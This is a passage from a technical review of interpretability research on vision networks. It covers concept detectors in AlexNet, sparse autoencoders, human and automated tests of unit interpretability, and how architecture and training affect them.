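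Elhage and colleagues use the rarity of features to explain why neurons that correspond cleanly to a feature seem to be rare in large language models but more common in image networks. Many features of text are extremely rare. For example, a person with a modest public profile may come up less than once in a million words. The fully connected layers in language models apply the same weights at every position in the text, so weight sharing doesn't guarantee clean units. But images and text differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of rarity.

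### Batch normalisation and wider layers

Two of the experiments by Zhou and colleagues changed AlexNet itself and then counted its concept detectors.

One experiment added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% for the ordinary network, but the number of detectors fell significantly. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because three ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

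Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation evens out the scale of the responses, which makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. They didn't test this, and one reason to doubt it is that batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. Like the ReLU, which the network still has, it therefore treats the axes differently from other directions. ResNet, which uses batch normalisation throughout, also had the most unique detectors of the architectures they compared, although it is much deeper and its last convolutional layer is wider. The cause of the drop measured in AlexNet is unclear.

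In the other experiment, Zhou and colleagues increased conv5 from 256 channels to 768, and in a second version they also tripled the number of channels in conv2 through conv4. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but conv5 had many more unique detectors. Increasing conv5 further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels did not add a significant number of unique detectors.

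This fits the idea that a shortage of units causes mixing, but it is weak evidence. The wider networks also replaced fc6 and fc7 with an average of each conv5 channel over all positions, connected directly to the output, which could by itself affect what the channels learn. And a layer with three times as many units can detect more concepts even if the share of mixed units stays the same. In the toy model, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns, so the number of features per dimension stays the same.

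Zhou and colleagues suggest that the plateau may occur because AlexNet can't separate any more concepts, or because additional concepts don't help it recognise scenes. The later units could also be detecting things that Broden doesn't label, or concepts that other units already match.

A network may also put several features on one neuron even when it has enough neurons for all of them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on this "incidental polysemanticity". *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they attributed it to noise in the neurons and training that favours sparse responses. Widening a layer would not necessarily prevent it.

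### Directions that are clearer than single channels

Beating random directions is a low bar, and later studies have searched for directions that are better than the axes.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored a direction by how similar its five most activating images are to one another. They measured similarity with an existing method that compares a trained AlexNet's responses to two images. To check the method, they used it to predict people's choices in an earlier experiment. It worked best for early layers, where it scored up to 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so they limited their main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

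They sorted images into groups with similar activity across the layer's 256 channels and used the centre of each group as a new direction. These directions scored higher than the single channels, and using 128, 256 or 512 of them made little difference. Since even 128 directions, half the number of channels, scored higher, the improvement doesn't require superposition, and the features might instead lie at an angle to the axes.

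Klindt and colleagues also added up the responses of every pair of channels $a$ and $b$ and compared the score $\mathrm{II}$ of the sum with that of the better channel:

$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a,b) = \mathrm{II}(a+b) - \max\big[\mathrm{II}(a),\,\mathrm{II}(b)\big]$$

Most pairs had a negative synergy, so the blend was less interpretable than the more interpretable of its two channels. But a good fraction had a positive synergy, and the channels that gained most tended to be hard to interpret alone. This is consistent with the rotation experiment, because most blends reduce interpretability while a few selected ones increase it.

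In untrained networks, the grouping method also found clearer directions than the single channels, so part of its advantage must come from the images and the method itself rather than from anything the network learned. Images that produce similar activity often look alike, even when the weights are random.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested 481 people instead of relying on an automatic score. In a version of Borowski and colleagues' test, participants chose which of two new images would strongly activate a unit. The study used 80 units each from ResNet50 and VGG16, both trained on ImageNet.

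For every unit, Colin and colleagues also found a matching direction by dictionary learning, which describes the responses of a layer as combinations of a limited set of directions. They took the 300 images that activated the unit most and stored the responses of its whole layer in a table $A$. They then approximated this table as

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the layer, and $Z$ records how much of each direction an image contains. The method extracts ten directions and keeps the one that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.

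In the first experiment, people could sometimes find the answer without identifying the pattern. For example, if all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, people could choose the picture without a monkey. The other experiments therefore matched the two sets of images by subject as closely as possible.

| Correct choices (guessing gives 50%) | Single units | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
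| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary directions were significantly clearer than single units in all three experiments. If people either knew the answer or guessed, the second row implies that they knew it in 52% of trials with single units and 70% with dictionary directions. Single channels are therefore quite meaningful, but they are not the best axes. In both networks, dictionary directions from deeper layers were easier to interpret, while single units showed no significant trend with depth.

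The directions gave clearer images than the matching units and mattered about as much to the network's decisions. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their matching of subjects was only partly successful. They chose each direction because it was prominent among one unit's top images, and they note that directions found from a whole layer's responses still need testing.

They then measured how closely the dictionary directions line up with single units. For a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in a layer of $p$ units, the score is

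$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \sum_i |d_i| \Big/ \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

The alignment score is 1 if a direction uses only one unit and 0 if it uses all of them equally. The average was 0.45 in VGG16 and 0.40 in ResNet50. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, so many of these patterns are far from belonging to a single channel. The two networks were about equally interpretable when judged by single units, but ResNet50 was clearly better when judged by dictionary directions. Any comparison between architectures, including one between convolutional and fully connected networks, could also depend on which of the two is judged. The alignment score needs no spatial map, so researchers could calculate it for fc6 as well as conv5.

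### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary longer than the layer it describes. It approximates the responses at one position as

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction and $f_i(\mathbf{h})$ is its strength. A penalty on the total strength keeps most strengths at zero for any given input. Because there are more directions than channels, the method can in principle recover features in superposition, which no rotation can do.

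Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues had found families of curve detectors. Each autoencoder learned two to eight times as many directions as there were channels in the layer or branch it was trained on. Because the images that activate a direction most strongly can be misleading, Gorton also examined images from ten levels of activation for each direction.

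Some of the new directions detected curves at angles that no single neuron covered. Others came from neurons that had been hard to interpret. One neuron that Olah and colleagues couldn't categorise separated into directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. Another, which responded to curves at two very different angles, separated mainly into a detector for each angle and a third direction that still responded to both. A stronger penalty weakened the third direction and strengthened the other two. Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how common they are.

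InceptionV1 divides some layers into branches with different filter sizes. In a dictionary trained on a whole layer, features spanned more than one branch, although Gorton had at first assumed that each would stay within one. Even the most specialised features had only about 80% of their positive weights in the branch with the largest filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied these branches further with autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of directions to be active at once. This constraint leaves fewer directions that never activate.

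*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes another method, by Hesse and colleagues, that splits a polysemantic channel of a convolutional network into several channels that each respond to one concept. This is possible when different concepts reach the channel through different patterns of activity in the layer below. Hesse and colleagues rewired the network to make the split, without retraining it. Their method suggests that at least some mixed channels are sums of separate detectors, which can occur because the network freely mixes channels at each position.

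*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) reports that larger sparse dictionaries generally reduced the overlap between concept directions taken from a 512-channel convolutional layer, but the overlap rose again with 8,192 directions. Directions tend to overlap less in a larger space anyway, so less overlap doesn't show that the directions are easier for people to name.

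## The effects of training data, task and later architectures

Training changes AlexNet's weights but not its architecture. If convolution were the main reason for its interpretable units, AlexNet should have about as many of them whatever task it learns, and a network without convolution should have fewer. If the number instead varies greatly with the task, convolution could still be necessary for interpretable units, but it can't be sufficient.

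### The same AlexNet with different training

In their longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNets with different training by counting the distinct concepts that conv5 units matched. A network trained on 365 kinds of scene had the highest count, and training on scenes gave more detectors than training on ImageNet's objects. Their explanation is that a scene contains many objects, so detecting beds and lamps helps a network recognise a bedroom. The labels may also favour the scene networks, because many of Broden's object and part labels come from a collection of scene photographs. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the scene network also had more object detectors when workers named the units without using Broden.

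Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 networks trained by self-supervision, in which the training target comes from the images or videos instead of from human labels. All but one had AlexNet's architecture or a close variant. Their tasks included reassembling shuffled pieces of a picture, ordering video frames and predicting a scene's sounds. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The sound and puzzle networks had some units for objects and parts, which may help with those tasks. A ResNet18 trained on captions written by people had many object detectors, so these detectors can form without category labels.

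The network trained to add colour to greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that units represent whatever the task requires. However, the greyscale input explains the result at least as well as the task does, because the units couldn't have learned to distinguish a red surface from a green one of the same brightness.

Without dropout in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, while accuracy fell only from about 50.0% to 49.2%.

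The first prediction therefore fails for objects. It may hold better for textures, which the self-supervised networks detected in large numbers. Perhaps convolution favours detectors for local patterns under almost any training, while object detectors need a task that rewards them. Testing this would require training fully connected networks on the same tasks.

Retraining a network shows how much single units depend on the task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and two others from dogs to horses and cows. Of the 117 units that changed, 109 switched to something with a similar shape, texture, colour or type of object. Retraining from scenes to ImageNet left 135 units with the same concept, but the number of object detectors slowly fell.

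### When the detectors appear

In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations. By then the network had processed about 2.6 million photographs (256 per iteration), or roughly one pass through its training set. Some units settled earlier, including one that matched snowy mountains after 2,446 iterations.

Zhou and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units start as texture detectors and then become object detectors. Some units did switch concepts, though. Two first matched roads, and later one matched cars and the other airplanes. Roads and runways often appear in the same pictures as cars and airplanes, so a unit could make that switch gradually.

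These results suggest that units that detect nameable objects come from training rather than the architecture alone. A stricter test is to look for such units in an untrained network.

### Face-selective neurons with random weights

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, searched for responses to faces in AlexNets with random weights. They explain in a follow-up, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, that they drew each weight from a normal distribution whose width depended on the size of the previous layer. This kept the signal at a similar strength from layer to layer.

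Baek and colleagues used greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In conv5, an average of 250 of the 43,264 neurons (0.6%) responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. Conv1 and conv2 had hardly any such neurons.

These neurons responded less to scrambled faces, and to distorted faces that kept the skin texture, than to intact faces, so they were not just detecting eyes or texture. They also responded more to new faces from four different sets of pictures than to other objects. When Baek and colleagues built each neuron's preferred image from light and dark blobs, the result had a face-like layout.

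Baek and colleagues' threshold for calling a neuron face-selective was lenient because they required a probability below 0.001 but didn't correct for testing so many neurons. If no neuron distinguished faces from other pictures, about 43 would still pass by chance, half of them by responding more to faces. Chance therefore accounts for about 22 of the 250, and the responses to new faces are also evidence that the selectivity wasn't due to chance. But a small difference in average response can be statistically significant without making a neuron a useful face detector.

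A more serious objection is that Baek and colleagues counted each position of a channel as a separate unit, so their 250 units are single neurons. A channel that detected faces would contain a cluster of face-selective neurons around the place where the face appeared, and most other channels would contain none. Instead, the number of face-selective neurons did not differ significantly between channels, and with 256 channels, the average was about one per channel. This looks more like random filters that happen to fit a face's layout at one position than like the face channel that Yosinski and colleagues found in a trained AlexNet, whose response moved with the face across the picture.

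Ordinary ImageNet training also made the face-selective neurons less selective. They became more selective only when Baek and colleagues added face pictures to ImageNet. If AlexNet's nameable units first arose from random wiring, one might expect training to strengthen them, at least for things as common in photographs as faces.

Faces may also be an unusually easy case. Baek and colleagues looked for neurons selective for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found them for only 39. Categories with a simple layout, such as gazania flowers, tended to have more selective neurons.

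The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of convolution, because Baek and colleagues removed the fully connected layers before testing. They attribute the result to the random weights and the stack of layers, which a fully connected network could also have.

### More channels, more concepts

Zhou and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet represented the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. All five are convolutional, so convolution can't explain the order. Zhou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but the layers also differ in width. ResNet's has 2,048 channels, while AlexNet's has 256.

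When they divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG came first. That correction has its own bias, because several units often match the same concept and count only once. An invented example shows the effect:

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 256 | 2,048 |
| Units that match a concept | 128 | 1,024 |
| Distinct concepts | 80 | 200 |
| Distinct concepts per unit | 31% | 10% |
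| Share of units that match a concept | 50% | 50% |

The wide layer has more distinct concepts and the narrow one has more concepts per unit, but a randomly chosen unit is equally likely to be nameable in both. Zhou and colleagues chose the number of distinct concepts to measure how much a network covers. The last row would be more useful for judging how interpretable single units are.

### Nine networks and 130,000 answers

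The two-choice test of Borowski and colleagues suits comparisons between architectures because it needs neither labelled concepts nor a map of responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used it on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants chose between two new images, using nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images as a guide.

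The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. Two were vision transformers. The researchers drew 84 units from each network, first choosing a layer at random so that wide layers wouldn't dominate. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

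People chose correctly about 80% of the time when they had photographs as a guide, whichever network the unit came from. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet. The vision transformers and ConvNeXt scored slightly lower, although most differences between networks were not significant. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so a lack of convolution can't explain all the lower scores.

The results also depended heavily on how extreme the two new images were. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the strongest image with one from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, and made a similar change at the weak end. Accuracy fell sharply when photographs were the guide and came close to chance when synthetic images were. A score of 80% therefore means that people understand a unit's extreme responses, but they may still not understand most of its behaviour.

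People can also choose correctly by elimination, using only the weakly activating images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should then have dropped to 50%.

| | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) |
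|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57% | 57% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses, because the transformer gains more over its own baseline. But the transformer also has more room to improve, and both networks close the same share of the gap between their baseline and 100%. The convolutional network's lead disappears by either measure.

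### A score without human judges

Using people to test every unit in a network is too expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the two-choice test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses DreamSim, an existing measure of how similar two images look to people.

Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating examples and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. For a new image $q$, the program calculates its average similarity $s$ to each set and takes the difference:

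$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

If $q^+$ is the new image that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that activates it weakly, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials. The constant $\alpha$ sets the program's confidence, and the researchers fitted it to a random 5% of the units that people had judged.

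Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the bracket equals 0.4. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66, because the similarities lie between −1 and 1. Many published scores exceed 0.9, so the program presumably divides by 0.16. Dividing gives $p = \sigma(2.5)$, or about 0.92.

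The score agrees well with human results, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Noise in the human data limits the single-unit correlation to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest. In a new experiment with 236 people, the units predicted to be easy were easier than random ones, and those predicted to be hard were harder.

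But a program that imitates people on this test also has the test's flaws. The formula counts similarity to the weak examples as well as to the strong ones, so a unit can score well by elimination. The main results also use only the most extreme images.

### What 835 networks show

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which did not include AlexNet. They left out each network's first and last layers. They counted each channel, averaged over all positions, as one unit, and in layers without positions they counted each neuron as one.

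The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet ranked first of all 835 networks here, though it ranked fourth of five in Network Dissection. The networks differed mostly in their least interpretable units, since the best units scored about equally well in every network.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The table lists some of the networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and score.

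| Network | Design | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Convolutional | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | Convolutional | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | Convolutional | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | Vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B/8 | Vision transformer | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | Convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

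The convolutional networks score highest but are the least accurate in this group. EVA-02 small scores within 0.02 of GoogLeNet and is far more accurate, so a vision transformer's units can score nearly as well as those of the best convolutional networks.

Network Dissection found the opposite link with accuracy. Networks with more object detectors did better when Zhou and colleagues used the last convolutional layer's responses to classify three other image collections. Both findings can be true, because an accurate network may detect many different objects, which raises its count of detectors, and also have many units that people can't make sense of, which lowers its average interpretability. The comparison also included self-supervised networks, which had few object detectors and did worse at classification.

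A similar contrast appears during training. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its average score was above chance before training, apparently because many units with random weights respond to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass, mostly in the deeper layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. Colour detectors are easy to understand, but they are not counted as object detectors.

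### Convolutional and linear layers

The same collection allows the largest available comparison of convolutional layers with linear layers, which are fully connected layers before any nonlinearity. Linear layers scored higher than convolutional layers, and both mostly scored higher than layers that only rescale responses. The differences were small but statistically significant.

This result is only weak evidence against the belief that convolution makes units easier to interpret, because it reveals little about networks without weight sharing. Most linear layers in modern image networks are very different from fc6. A vision transformer uses the same weights for every patch, so its linear layers are equivalent to convolutions with filters one patch wide.

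The two kinds of layer also tend to occur in different networks, with different training and different depths. On average, interpretability scores start high, fall over the first fifth of a network, rise steadily and then drop again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tended to score higher, which fits the idea that a shortage of units causes mixing. Zimmermann and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.94 between width and score, but these are between averages over five groups of layers. Across individual convolutional and linear layers, the correlation was only about 0.25. Wider layers also tend to be deeper, so width may not be the cause.

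### Networks built only from fully connected layers

All-MLP image networks, such as MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, come closer to removing convolution. They turn each image patch into a list of channel values, then alternate between two kinds of fully connected layer. One mixes the channels within each patch, using the same weights for every patch. The other mixes the patches within each channel, using the same weights for every channel.

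These networks have no local connections between patches, but they still share weights. The step that turns patches into channel values is effectively a convolution, because it applies one set of filters to every patch.

Of the 835 networks, the four with the widest spread of scores were all of this type: ResMLP-12, ResMLP-24, ResMLP-36 and GMixer-24, a variant of MLP-Mixer. Networks with such a wide spread had one group of units that scored about as well as units elsewhere and another that scored only slightly above chance. A wider spread generally went with a lower average, so these networks probably rank low overall.

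This is the best evidence in the collection for the second prediction, but what counts as a unit is a problem. Zimmermann and colleagues show one of the worst units from each of the four networks, and three of them come from layers that mix patches. In ResMLP, each output of such a layer belongs to a position in the picture, and the layer computes it separately for every channel. If the program averaged those outputs over channels, it was scoring a place rather than a pattern, and a low score would be expected. This can't explain every case, because the fourth unit comes from a layer that mixes channels. Scoring only the layers that mix channels would show how much of the low group remains.

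### One transformer design, different training

Vision transformers allow a further test of the first prediction because researchers have trained the same design in very different ways. Colin and colleagues compared six of these models. They studied directions found by sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Participants saw images that strongly activate a direction, with maps of where it responds, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. Chance performance was 50 on the study's scale.

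Four of the networks had the same design, ViT-B/16. The one trained on category labels scored 86. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, scored 79.7 and 71.4, and DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone, scored 79.6. As with AlexNet, training made a large difference while the architecture stayed the same, here about 15 points. Across the six networks, accuracy on ImageNet was not significantly related to the scores.

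The best predictor was how concentrated the responses were in one part of the image. Across the six networks, this measure of locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with how well people's written descriptions matched the images. A transformer can combine information from the whole image at every layer, so this concentration comes from training rather than from its wiring. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features.

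Six networks is a small sample, and a response confined to one spot may simply be easier to click on. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for the same pattern among single units and found no reliable link between how localised a unit's responses were and how well people predicted them.
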